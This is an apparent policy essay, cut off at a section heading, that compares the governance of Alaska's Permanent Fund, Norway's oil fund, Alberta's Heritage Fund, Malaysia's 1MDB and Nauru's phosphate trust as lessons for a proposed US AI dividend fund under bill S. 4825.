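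State senator Bill Wielechowski sued, along with two former legislators, one of whom, Clem Tillion, had pushed the original dividend bill through the legislature for Hammond. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently commit the fund's income to dividends, so that the money would go out each year without a new vote and no governor could veto it.

The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in 2017. Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted legislators to reconsider all spending each year. The 1976 amendment exempted the money paid into the principal but not the income the principal earns, so the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

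This legal difference explains much of what happened to the fund. Politicians need the voters' consent to take the principal, but they can cut the dividend with just a budget or a veto. The court also noted that the legislature had approved the dividend money separately every year since 1982. The legislature had never been legally required to follow the formula. The formula lasted more than three decades because legislators chose to keep it, presumably with their voters in mind, and this is the best support for Hammond's theory.

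The political balance changed as oil revenue fell. The Alaska Senate says oil taxes once supplied 85 percent of state government's money. Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980, over Hammond's objections, and it has no state sales tax. In 2018 the legislature therefore began using the fund's earnings to pay for public services as well as dividends.

The 2018 law introduced a percent-of-value draw. Each year the legislature may take 5 percent of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the average was $79.9 billion and the draw was $4.0 billion. Because the average covers five years, the next draw would fall by only about 10 percent if the fund lost half its value in one year. The one-year average in S. 4825 would give much less protection against such a loss.

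The legislature never repealed the old dividend formula, so Alaska now has one law limiting the total draw and another allotting most of it to residents. The table shows how much of the $4.0 billion draw each dividend would use if it were funded entirely from the draw. The costs come from *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD* (Smith, 2026), except for the cost of the $1,200 dividend, which is calculated using the same number of recipients.

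| Dividend in 2026 | Cost | Share of the draw | Left for public services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula, about $3,800 | $2.5 billion | 62% | $1.5 billion |
| House draft budget, $1,500 | $992 million | 25% | $3.0 billion |
| Actual payment, $1,200 | $790 million | 20% | $3.2 billion |

The draw supplies more than 60 percent of Alaska's general-purpose budget, so paying the full dividend under the formula would mean deep cuts to services, new taxes or spending from savings. In April 2026 the House rejected the $3,800 dividend. Its all-Republican minority wanted the full amount, while a multiparty coalition preferred to spend more on schools and other services.

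Hammond had a good argument against balancing the budget by cutting the dividend. A $1,000 cut costs a family of four $4,000 whether it earns $40,000 or $400,000, while pipeline workers and fishermen who earn money in Alaska but live elsewhere lose nothing. An income tax would take more from richer families, and Hammond estimated that outsiders would pay about a fifth of any new tax. But legislators have found it easier to cut the dividend than to bring back an income tax.

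Voters still have some influence on the size of the payment. Chilkat Valley News reports that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. Hammond expected recipients to guard the savings against politicians, but politicians can also win recipients over by offering to spend the savings on them. The Alaska Senate accused the governor of wanting to draw more than 5 percent from the earnings reserve to pay a larger dividend. The Senate was a party to that dispute, but Governor Mike Dunleavy's budget for the following fiscal year, released in December 2025, likewise combined a $3,800 dividend with a $1.8 billion draw from state savings.

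The 5 percent limit might not stop this, because it is also an ordinary law. When the Alaska Senate made its accusation, the state's highest court had not decided whether such a limit binds later legislatures. The trustees want to merge the two accounts and put a spending limit in the constitution. Merging the accounts would also solve a practical problem. While they are separate, the state could not pay for dividends or services from the fund if several bad years emptied the earnings reserve, even with tens of billions of dollars still in the principal.

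S. 4825 would give Americans even less protection than Alaskans have, because the fund's principal would also be protected only by an ordinary law, which a later Congress could repeal. Protecting the principal as Alaska does would require amending the US Constitution.

### Did people work less?

If everyone receives money whether or not they work, some people may work less. This is hard to measure in Alaska because nearly everyone gets the dividend, which leaves no comparable group of Alaskans who don't.

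Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other states. They chose the weights so that the average resembled Alaska in employment, age, education and industry between 1977 and 1981, before the dividend began. For employment, the average combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. Any gap that opened between Alaska and this average from 1982 to 2014 could then be an effect of the dividend.

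They found no effect on employment. The share of people with jobs was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in the mix, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher. The share working part-time, which was about 10 percent before the dividend, was 1.8 points higher (interval 0.4 to 3.2). The increase seems to have come mainly from married women. It is unclear from the study whether some full-time workers cut their hours or people without jobs took part-time ones.

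Jones and Marinescu checked whether chance could explain the results by repeating the comparison about 1,800 times for other states and starting years, as though each state had introduced a dividend that year. About 94 percent of these placebo tests produced a larger employment gap than Alaska's, but only 2 percent produced a larger gap in part-time work.

Research on lottery winners suggests that a payment of this size should have reduced employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think the dividend discouraged some work, but recipients' spending created enough local jobs to make up for it. They did not test this explanation directly.

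The study has important limits. It covers a single state and has only five years of data from before the dividend. Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980, which may have encouraged work and hidden some of the dividend's effect. The confidence interval is wide enough to include the loss of about one job in twenty. And the average family received only about $3,900 a year, so the results provide little evidence about payments large enough to live on.

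S. 4825's supporters predict a national dividend of about $1,020, which is close to what Alaska pays now, so the study is a reasonable guide to how individuals might respond. The boost to local jobs might not carry over, because Alaska's fund brings in money from investments around the world, whereas a national AI dividend would largely move income from some Americans to others.

### Trouble among the trustees

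The fund's managers have found it hard to stay out of politics as the state has come to rely on the fund's earnings. In December 2021 the trustees voted five to one to fire the executive director, Angela Rodell, despite record returns. A legislative committee hired lawyers to find out why. *Report of Investigation Regarding Termination of Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation Executive Director* (Trickey, Slottee and Scully, 2022) found no evidence that the governor had ordered the firing. Most of the trustees had lost confidence in Rodell's leadership and worried about losing investment staff.

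The same report nevertheless described the corporation as "enmeshed in politics by virtue of its structure and purpose". A few months before the firing, Rodell had posted on Twitter that the governor's spending bill would use $3 billion of the $9.3 billion then available in the earnings reserve. The governor's staff complained to a trustee, and another trustee called the post a "backhanded critique of the Governor". Because the reserve pays for both schools and dividends, even stating its balance can look like taking sides.

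A more direct conflict of interest emerged in 2024. Governor Dunleavy had appointed Gabrielle Rubenstein, who ran the private equity firm Manna Tree, as a trustee in 2022. Leaked emails published in Alaska Landmine's *Permanent Fund board member set up meetings between money managers* showed that she had arranged meetings between the fund's staff and her father, David Rubenstein. He had invested in Manna Tree and had co-founded Carlyle, an investment firm that already managed about $800 million for the fund. She also tried to set up a meeting with another Manna Tree investor, the president of a different investment firm.

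The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund leaders vote to hire law firm to investigate leaker* quotes an email in which the fund's chief investment officer questioned whether conflicts were "clouding the independence of her positions". The trustees voted unanimously for an outside investigation of the leak and of six years of contacts between trustees and staff.

Rubenstein resigned that summer, citing the demands of her firm and the toll on her health, and maintained that she had always followed the fund's policies. Her spokesman said that introducing investment managers was part of a trustee's job and that the fund never invested with anyone she had referred (Halftermeyer 2024, *A CEO abruptly resigned from a board after leaked emails*). The emails document a conflict of interest but not any resulting loss to the fund.

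Governor Dunleavy also commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. *Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation Governance Study Released* (2025), a summary from the governor's office, reported that the review found trustees and staff committed to high ethical standards and recommended changes to the trustees' communications policy and written guidance for them. The same office had appointed Rubenstein, so its summary deserves some caution. Conflicts of interest are difficult to avoid because people who know enough about investing to oversee an $80 billion fund often have investment businesses of their own. The ban on recent AI company employees in S. 4825 would reduce such conflicts but also exclude many of the people who understand the industry best.

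## How has Norway kept its fund out of politics, and where has that failed?

Norway's oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, is more than 20 times as large as Alaska's, but no Norwegian receives a dividend from it. It was worth about $2.1 trillion in November 2025. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) reports a value of 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026. The government may spend about 3 percent of the fund a year, and the money goes into the ordinary state budget.

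Politicians set the fund's general rules and leave individual investments to the central bank. This separation came under strain in November 2025, when parliament stopped the fund from excluding companies on ethical grounds. The finance minister had worried that the fund might otherwise have to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google.

### Who decides what

Norway created the fund in 1990 and gave it ethical rules in 2004, according to PeaceLink's *Stoltenberg and the suspension of the Norwegian sovereign wealth fund's ethics rules*. The first money arrived in 1996, because the government pays in only when it has more oil revenue than it needs to balance its budget. When it has less, it withdraws money. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* shows that by June 2026 the state had paid in 6,285 billion kroner and withdrawn 687 billion. Investment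 returns had added 15,210 billion, about two-thirds of the fund's value.

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) explains how three bodies share responsibility for the fund. Parliament passes the law that governs it and endorses the decisions that most affect its risk. The finance ministry chooses the investment strategy, including the 70 percent target for shares. The central bank, Norges Bank, buys the investments and votes the shares without consulting the ministry about individual companies.

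The central bank has little freedom either. The ministry gives it a benchmark index of thousands of companies and bonds, and the bank may depart from it only within set limits. The ministry attributes about 97 percent of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the index. A minister who wanted the fund to buy into a friend's company would therefore have to persuade the central bank to depart from the index, and anyone could then find the purchase in the published list of holdings. Index investing is also cheap, and management cost 0.038 percent of the fund's value in 2025.

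### Rules that limit temptation

Norway bars its fund from investing at home. Suppose a shipyard with 800 workers is about to close in a closely fought constituency. If the fund could buy Norwegian shares, the local member of parliament could press it to rescue the yard. Because it can't, the member has to ask for a subsidy instead, which competes openly with schools and hospitals for money in the state budget. The finance ministry says the fund is "not a policy tool for pursuing objectives other than long-term saving". Investing abroad also keeps oil money from driving up prices in Norway.

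Norway also has a much smaller state fund that invests in Norway and the other Nordic countries. It was worth 417 billion kroner at the end of 2025 and has beaten its benchmark by about one percentage point a year since 2007, so domestic investment by a state fund can evidently succeed. But the main fund is about 50 times larger, and politicians would have much more to gain from steering it.

Another rule caps the share of any one company that the fund may own. According to PeaceLink, the fund holds about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, so it is usually a minor shareholder. The central bank also publishes all the fund's holdings and votes. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) argues that this openness preserves the confidence of parliament and the public.

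S. 4825 has a similar rule on publishing votes, but the bill conflicts with the other two because its fund would hold very large stakes in domestic companies.

### How much Norway can spend

Norway's spending guideline is based on the fund's expected real return, or return after inflation. If the fund earns 3 percent more than inflation and the government spends 3 percent of the fund, its purchasing power stays the same. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*, the government set the rate at 4 percent in 2001 and lowered it to 3 percent starting with the 2018 budget. *Government reins in Oil Fund use*, from Norway's News in English, reports that the leaders who proposed tying withdrawals to lower expected returns had drawn more oil money than any of their predecessors.

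The 3 percent rate allows 660 billion kroner of spending a year, based on the fund's value at the end of September 2026. The old 4 percent rate would have allowed 881 billion. The official calculation uses the fund's value at the start of each year, so the limit for 2027 will differ somewhat.

| Budget year | Fund at start of year (billion kroner) | 3% of the fund | Spending | Spending as a share of the fund |
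| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 15,761 | 473 | 410 | 2.6% |
| 2025 | 19,735 | 592 | 534 | 2.7% |
| 2026 | 21,268 | 638 | 579 | 2.7% |
| 2027 (proposed) | 22,014 (September 2026) | 660 | 608 | 2.7% |

Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports the 2027 proposal. The proposal's 2.7 percent figure is based on the assumption that the fund will grow a little by January.

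Governments have deliberately kept spending below 3 percent because the guideline is a long-run average and they are supposed to spend more in a recession. The ministry estimates that spending 2.7 percent in normal years will come to about 3 percent over time. The rate also looks cautious given that the fund has earned about 4.5 percent a year after inflation and costs since 1998.

The guideline applies to the "structural" deficit, an estimate of how much oil money the budget would need in a normal year. In the original 2026 budget the estimate was 579 billion kroner, but the government expected to transfer only 452 billion, mostly because a tax reform would bring in extra revenue that year. By using the structural figure, the ministry avoids treating a temporary windfall as room for permanent spending.

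A crash would test the arrangement. If the fund lost a third of its September value, 3 percent of what remained would be 440 billion kroner, or 168 billion less than the government plans to spend in 2027. Under the guideline, the government would close that gap over several years. Alaska's five-year average spreads out such cuts automatically, but Norway depends on politicians to make them.

### What protects a fund without a dividend

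Jay Hammond expected Alaskans to defend their fund because it paid them. Norway's fund has lasted without paying residents a dividend. In an undated estimate, Reuters put the fund at $326,000 per resident. Three percent of that is about $9,800, roughly eight times Alaska's 2026 dividend. But if Norway paid each resident that much, it would have to replace more than a quarter of its central government's funding.

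The most obvious protection is that Norway has not needed to draw down the fund. In the 2026 budget, the ministry expected 521 billion kroner of net oil income, enough to cover the 452 billion deficit in the rest of the budget and save 69 billion. The fund also expected to collect 461 billion in interest, dividends and similar income, slightly more than that deficit. A fund made up of AI companies that pay small dividends would have neither the oil income nor the large investment income.

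Norwegians still pay high taxes. The budget included 1,560 billion kroner in expected taxes from the mainland economy, more than three times the transfer from the fund. Unlike Alaska, Norway kept its other sources of revenue while it was saving.

Cross-party agreement has probably helped too. The ministry reports broad support for the fund's structure, guideline and investment strategy under successive governments. It has an interest in saying so, but its budgets support the claim. A Conservative-led government lowered the guideline's spending rate to 3 percent, and the present Labour government has planned to spend less than that.

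Trust and competent administration also helped, but their effect is harder to measure. Norway already had a capable central bank and finance ministry when it set up the fund, and another country could copy the 3 percent guideline much faster than it could build those institutions. Norway's success alone can't show how much the rules helped.

People can support the fund without supporting its purely financial purpose. Reuters reports that a citizens' panel recommended setting aside part of the fund for sustainable investments in developing countries, accepting higher risk and lower returns. That may be a good use of the money, but it would make the fund a policy tool, which the ministry says it is not.

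### Has the fund made Norway careless?

The guideline limits spending only as a percentage of the fund, so when the stock market rises, the government can spend much more and still comply. Planned spending rose 41 percent between 2024 and 2026, from 410 to 579 billion kroner. As a share of the mainland economy, it rose from 10.2 percent to 13.1 percent in the original budget.

Critics argue that having so much money available from the fund weakens budget discipline, because a government that can use it to pay for a new programme does not have to close an old one or ask whether the old one works. They also argue that spending the money makes the economy less productive, for example by drawing workers into publicly funded jobs and away from firms that have to compete abroad.

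The criticism of budget discipline has some official support. MojaNorwegia's *Experts Criticize Norway's Budget. They Calculate How to Save 40 Billion Kroner* (2026) reports that the country's fiscal advisory council found that the 2026 budget relied on one-off revenues. The ministry can reply that some of the recent increase was a response to war, since the budget included 85 billion kroner of support for Ukraine. It also calculated that the budget would raise mainland output by only 0.1 percent that year, too little to overheat the economy.

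The claim about productivity is harder to assess because nobody can observe how Norway would have done with oil but no fund. Without the fund, it might well have spent the oil money faster. Low unemployment, which the government forecasts at 2.1 percent for 2027, doesn't settle the question, because people can be employed in unproductive jobs.

The same weakness would affect any AI fund that let the government spend a fixed percentage of the fund's value. If AI shares tripled in price, Congress could spend three times as much, and the new spending commitments would be painful to reverse after a crash.

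### The pause in ethical exclusions

In 2021 the Norwegian parliament unanimously affirmed that the fund has two equally important ethical aims, to earn returns for present and future generations and to avoid companies that contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which to exclude, but Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant's 'Ethical' Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament* explains that Norges Bank's board made the final decision. The excluded companies included Boeing and Lockheed Martin, because they make parts for nuclear weapons.

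The war in Gaza made exclusions much more controversial. In 2025 the fund sold half of its Israeli holdings. It also sold its shares in Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israel had used in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the Caterpillar sale, according to Reuters' *Norway pauses wealth fund's ethical divestments*.

The Council on Ethics planned to look at technology companies next. A United Nations special rapporteur had accused Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet of giving Israel's government broad access to their cloud and AI technology. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) reports that finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared the existing rules could lead the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies. He thought this would undermine the fund's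 purpose as a broad, diversified investor.

Early on 4 November 2025, the government proposed suspending the main sanction in the fund's ethical rules, which had taken years to develop. Parliament approved the suspension the same day by 85 votes to 17, in a chamber of 169, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). Labour relied on the centre-right opposition because the left-wing parties that help it pass its budgets opposed the measure.

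The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) sets out temporary rules that keep some ethical safeguards during the pause. The council still looks for companies that violate the guidelines, but it gives their names to Norges Bank without recommending exclusion. The bank can question those companies, vote against their boards and possibly sell shares within its ordinary investment mandate, but it cannot make new ethical exclusions.

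Stoltenberg had a real financial concern. The seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15 percent of the fund's shares. If the fund had sold them and spread the money over its other shares, and the seven had then returned 10 percentage points more than the rest, its share portfolio would have earned about 1.5 points less that year. At the fund's current value, that is around 240 billion kroner. If the seven had done worse than the rest, the fund would have gained by selling.

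It is less clear that a sale was likely. *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) quotes Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, telling Bloomberg that the decision "had no root in reality". The procedure gives her view some support, because Norges Bank could have rejected a recommendation to sell. But the bank would then have had to defend keeping companies that the council, its own ethical adviser, had condemned. The government avoided that dispute by acting before the council had reached a conclusion.

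Arild Hermstad, leader of the Greens, complained that a big enough company could now do whatever it wanted. Kirsti Bergstø of the Socialist Left accused the government of accommodating President Trump and "tech oligarchs". Stoltenberg acknowledged that the US had publicly raised concerns, but nobody outside the government can say how much those concerns influenced the government. Even the possibility that they did is a problem for a fund that is supposed to be separate from foreign policy. A national fund that depends heavily on a few foreign companies is more exposed to threats from their home government.

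### What the review recommended

A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former head of Norges Bank, delivered its review on 15 October 2026. It proposed that the fund should generally try to influence a company before excluding it, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The Council on Ethics would remain independent and assess the risk of serious violations, but it would no longer recommend a response. Norges Bank would decide whether to use its influence or sell.

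The committee also proposed letting the fund invest in nuclear weapons producers from Norway's nuclear-armed allies. Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, had called it a paradox that Norway relied on NATO's nuclear deterrent but banned the fund from investing in the companies that produce it.

*Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the committee would allow economic considerations to outweigh ethical ones. This would make it easier to keep a very large company that behaves badly, since selling it would cost the fund more. Amnesty International warned in *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* that the proposals could weaken independent scrutiny of human rights and reduce transparency. The committee wants the fund to keep publishing its exclusions and the reasons for them, but if the council stops recommending measures, outsiders will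 no longer see when the bank has overruled it.

The recommendations divided the parties. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reports that the Greens, the Socialist Left and the Liberals attacked the nuclear proposal, the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it, and the Conservatives called the review a good starting point. The government will consult the public before making its own proposal, and the temporary rules will apply until a new framework replaces them. The Norwegian trade union confederation LO (2026) says Stoltenberg has assured it that the framework for 2027 onwards will be based on UN and OECD standards for responsible business.

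### Norway as a shareholder in AI

Through their fund, Norwegians already own a large stake in the companies that dominate AI. In November 2025, the fund's shares in the seven largest American technology companies were worth at least $220 billion, or about $40,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. That is about twice as much per person as S. 4825 would put into its fund, though the comparison is rough because the seven companies also earn money from phones, advertising and online shopping. Norway bought its shares on the open market, without a special tax or a negotiation with any company.

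This stake carries a large risk. Technology companies of all kinds made up 32.2 percent of the fund's shares in June 2026, worth about 5,300 billion kroner. If they lost half their value, the fund would lose more than the government takes from it in four years. In February 2026 the finance ministry asked Norges Bank to analyse how concentrated the share portfolio had become.

The stake brings much less control than you might expect from its size. In the first half of 2026 the fund voted on 75,757 resolutions at 6,899 shareholder meetings, or more than 400 a day. It also held 2,058 meetings with companies and raised governance or sustainability at 43 percent of them. It asked most often about capital management, climate change and staff, not about AI safety.

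Anyone can look up how the fund voted at an AI company, but it is unclear how often its votes changed the result. It can't have been often if its holdings are typically around 1.5 percent. If every shareholder votes and a resolution needs a majority, a 1.5 percent holder decides the result only when the resolution's other supporters have between 48.5 and 50 percent of the votes. At Anthropic, the founders' majority would decide the general vote however the fund voted.

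Norges Bank may have more influence in private meetings, since managers would rather not have one of the world's largest investors criticise them in public. Citizens cannot easily check that influence, because a voting record does not show what the bank asked for or what the company agreed to. The threat of exclusion used to strengthen the bank's position, but that threat will return only if the new framework restores exclusions and companies believe that Norway would sell its shares.

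## What went wrong in public funds that were raided or wasted?

The Canadian province of Alberta founded its oil fund in 1976, the same year as Alaska. Alberta has saved about C$6,400 per resident, while Alaska has saved about C$168,000. Alberta's governments legally stopped saving and spent the fund's income. Malaysia's 1MDB fund lost billions to theft, and Nauru's phosphate trust lost its wealth through overspending, bad investments and debt. In all three places, the people who wanted the money could change or get around the rules that protected it.

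### Alberta and Alaska

According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Alberta Heritage Savings Trust Fund*, Alberta at first paid 30 percent of its revenue from oil, gas and other non-renewable resources into the fund each year and left the earnings there to grow. In mid-1982 the province began moving the earnings into its ordinary budget. It halved the deposits the following year and suspended them in April 1987, after oil prices collapsed. By then the budget relied on the fund, whose income had covered two months of provincial spending in 1985–86. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Alberta squandered the Heritage Fund* adds that from the mid-1980s the province often withdrew more than the fund had earned that year.

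Some of the money went into projects in Alberta. By 1993 these included C$391 million for a health sciences centre and C$419 million for oil sands technology, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. These projects were not necessarily bad. The oil sands later became Alberta's main source of oil, so the research may have repaid its cost many times over. But the province received that benefit as royalties, and it spent most of those too. Unpublished's *Alberta's fund a cautionary tale for Carney's national sovereign wealth fund* reports that less than 5 percent of Alberta's resource revenue has ever gone into the fund.

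Spending the earnings did great damage on its own. The fund was worth C$12.7 billion in 1987. If it had earned 6 percent a year and reinvested all its earnings, it would have reached about C$123 billion by 2026 without another deposit. The Government of Alberta's *Heritage Savings Trust Fund* puts its actual value at C$32.0 billion in March 2026, and most of the increase since 1987 is inflation.

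*Alberta dividend key to growing the Heritage Fund*, from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, compares resource revenue in Alaska and Alberta. The table combines its figures with current populations of about 740,000 in Alaska and 5 million in Alberta, and converts Alaska's fund to Canadian dollars at 72 US cents each.

| | Alaska | Alberta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fund in spring 2026 | C$124 billion | C$32 billion |
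| Fund per resident | C$168,000 | C$6,400 |
| Resource revenue, 1976–2023 | C$183 billion | C$289 billion |
| Revenue per current resident | C$247,000 | C$58,000 |
| Fund as a share of that revenue | 68% | 11% |

Alaska's fund is about 26 times as large per resident, but Alaska also had about four times as much revenue per resident to save from. Relative to that revenue, its fund is still about six times as large.

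The Fraser Institute thinks a dividend would help Alberta's fund grow because Albertans would then defend the fund. But the institute's *Alberta government must embrace new fiscal approach to keep ‘Heritage Fund’ promise* offers another explanation: Alberta's saving rules were ordinary laws that governments could easily drop. Alaska had both a dividend and a constitutional rule on deposits, while Alberta had neither, so comparing the two can't show which mattered more. The comparison also doesn't show that Albertans were worse off overall, since they received the money as public services and lower taxes.

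Alberta has since tightened its rules, and since 2022–23 the fund has kept its income unless the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, authorises a withdrawal. The government wants the fund to reach C$250 billion by 2050. To do so, it would have to grow by about 9 percent a year, including any new deposits. The fund earned 8.0 percent in 2025–26, so the plan depends on regular deposits or unusually good returns, and on ministers not withdrawing money for 24 years.

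### How 1MDB lost $3.5 billion

Malaysia set up 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) in 2009 to invest in the country's development. The fund had no oil savings and raised most of its money by borrowing, partly with government guarantees.

Prime Minister Najib Razak chaired 1MDB's board of advisers. The company needed his approval to appoint directors and senior managers, and to make any commitment that might affect a government guarantee. He was also finance minister, and the finance ministry was the company's only shareholder.

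US prosecutors described three main rounds of theft:

1. From 2009, officials diverted about $1 billion that 1MDB was supposedly investing in an energy venture. It went to a company controlled by Jho Low, a financier with no official post at the fund.
2. In 2012, 1MDB raised $3.5 billion by selling bonds. About $1.4 billion of it went to a shell company whose name closely copied that of a genuine Abu Dhabi state investor.
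3. In 2013, 1MDB sold another $3 billion of bonds, and more than $1.2 billion went to accounts controlled by Low's associates. About $680 million then reached Najib's personal account. He called it a Saudi donation.

Officials and their associates took more than $3.5 billion between 2009 and 2015, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seeks to Recover more than $1 Billion Obtained from Corruption*.

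Several people could have stopped this. The directors had approved sending the first $1 billion to the joint venture, not to Low, and their chairman resigned within weeks. The company changed auditors twice. Goldman Sachs earned about $600 million in fees for arranging the bonds, which gave it a strong reason not to ask hard questions. In 2015 Najib replaced the attorney general, whose office was investigating, and in 2016 the government classified the auditor general's report as an official secret.

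Most of these checks failed because Najib could remove whoever was responsible for them. He had no such power over foreign prosecutors or voters, and he lost the 2018 election. A Malaysian court first convicted him in 2020, over money from a former 1MDB subsidiary. By June 2024 the Justice Department had returned or helped return about $1.4 billion to Malaysia, 40 percent of its original estimate of the theft.

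### How Nauru used up its trust

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, grew rich by mining phosphate for fertiliser. Its government knew the phosphate would run out, so it paid surplus revenue into a trust. *Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that in good years mining brought in A$100–120 million and the government spent about A$30 million, leaving about A$80 million a year to save.

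By 1991 the trust held an estimated A$1.3 billion, or about A$130,000 per resident. Five percent of that was A$65 million, more than twice what the government spent per year in those good years. With a spending limit like Alaska's and a diversified portfolio, the trust might therefore have supported the island long after the mines closed.

But phosphate prices had begun to fall in about 1988, and the government drew on the trust and on its savings at the state bank rather than cut its spending to match. The trust had put much of its money into hotels and office buildings and had borrowed against them. In 2004 its creditors forced the sale of its best-known properties, including an office tower in Melbourne.

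The trust is best remembered for backing a London musical that flopped. Down To Earth's *From riches to rags* puts the loss at $2 million, about 0.2% of the roughly $1 billion the trust still had at the time.

Outside advisers may have contributed to the losses. The law firm Allens recounts in its published history that a partner in its London office worked on a major transaction for the trust in 1991, and that Nauru's government later worried about missing money. Some of the trust's money belonged to landowners, and a group of them took the trust to the Supreme Court of Nauru in *Amwano v Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust*. The court ruled in 2007, three years after the forced sales.

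In *A Dark History of the World's Smallest Island Nation*, Dauvergne blames greed and gross incompetence as well as colonial mismanagement. Foreign administrators mined Nauru for decades before it became independent in 1968, so the country began saving only after much of its phosphate was gone.

### Do politicians make funds perform worse?

Individual disasters can't show whether political involvement usually harms a fund. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) examines 2,662 investments that 29 sovereign wealth funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians in their management made 45 percent of their deals at home, compared with 31 percent for the others. The gap grew to 41 percentage points when the researchers gave larger deals more weight and adjusted for the use of outside managers.

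The politicians' funds also tended to buy into industries where share prices were higher relative to profits. Over the next year, those ratios fell by about 4 percent relative to the ratios in industries that other funds chose. Among the roughly 540 deals involving listed companies, returns over six months were 16 percent lower when politicians were involved. There was no statistically significant difference in companies' profits relative to their assets.

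Bernstein and colleagues say they cannot establish cause. A government that wants to build up local industry might put ministers on its fund's board and tell the fund to invest at home. The policy would then explain both the ministers and the home investment. The results partly fit this explanation, because the link between politicians and home investment was much stronger in funds with goals such as domestic development. But funds with politicians in their management overpaid whatever their stated goals. The evidence is also weaker than the 2,662 deals suggest, because only seven funds had politicians in their management, and the researchers knew who ran each fund only as of 2008, after the deals.

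American public pension funds allow a better comparison because they all have the same basic purpose. In *Political Representation and Governance*, Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018) studied how pension funds' returns from private equity (stakes in companies and property bought through private funds) varied with who sat on the pension funds' boards. They examined 13,559 investments made by 212 pension funds between 1990 and 2011.

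On a ten-person board, having one more official appointed by another official, instead of an appointed member of the pension plan, was associated with a return 0.91 percentage points lower per year. For officials who sat on the board automatically, such as state treasurers, the difference was 0.52 points. An average investment earned 10.4 percent a year. At that rate, $100 million would grow to about $269 million in ten years. At the lower rate associated with one more appointed official, it would grow to about $248 million.

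Poor returns might have led states to put more officials on boards, rather than officials causing the poor returns. To test this, Andonov and colleagues looked only at boards whose make-up had not changed during the period, including 47 unchanged since at least 1985, and still found the gap in returns. The gap also appeared between pension funds in the same state. These checks make reverse causation unlikely, but officials were not assigned to boards at random. A fund that gave politicians many seats in the 1970s may also have been more political in other ways.

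About half of the gap came from the kinds of private fund officials chose, which were often small, local or new. Officials' financial experience did not account for the gap, so ignorance does not seem to be the reason. For a pension fund with $10 billion, each additional $100,000 that the finance industry gave to board members' campaigns was also associated with returns 0.24 percentage points lower. In the clearest case of corruption that Andonov and colleagues describe, a former Connecticut treasurer with an MBA took bribes to steer pension money. One $27.5 million investment returned eight cents on the dollar.

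S. 4825's seven commissioners would also be political appointees, but they would have fewer chances to pick bad investments because the bill would largely determine which companies the fund owns. They would use their power mainly through votes and board seats, which neither study measured.

### Five routes to capture

Pressure to invest at home is hard to resist because voters can see the jobs a local investment saves but not the return the fund gives up. Norway gave in to this pressure before it had a fund. Bernstein and colleagues recount that in the 1970s and 1980s the country spent most of its oil windfall immediately, propped up failing shipyards, and gave much of its money for new ventures to friends or relatives of politicians and officials. Oil revenue then fell from $11.2 billion in 1985 to $2.4 billion in 1988, and many banks failed. Norway's later ban on domestic investment by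 its fund therefore probably helped prevent similar waste, although the crisis may also have taught politicians to be more careful.

A politician who controls appointments can influence a fund without giving a written order. Managers who know that a minister can replace them will often act on their guess about what the minister wants. Fixed terms and limits on dismissal help, as long as one person doesn't choose all the replacements.

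Secrecy allows thieves to steal from a fund more than once. The second and third rounds of theft at 1MDB would have been much harder if the public had known where the first $1 billion went. Even legitimate funds can reveal very little. When Bernstein and colleagues wrote, Abu Dhabi's main fund had recently published only its average returns over 20 and 30 years. But openness does little to prevent legal overspending. Alberta's fund declined even though residents could read about it in the newspaper.

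A government can get around rules on withdrawals by borrowing against a fund. Suppose the law forbids a government from spending a fund's $1 billion of savings but lets it borrow $500 million against them. If the government spends the loan and can't repay it, the lender takes half of the savings.

Emergency withdrawals are the hardest to prevent because helping in a crisis is a legitimate use of savings. But emergency measures can become permanent. Alberta suspended its deposits during an oil slump in 1987, and its latest deposit, almost 40 years later, still came from whatever surplus cash was available. If a rule restarted deposits automatically when revenue recovered, politicians who wanted to stop saving would at least have to vote for that openly.

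### Do the Santiago Principles help?

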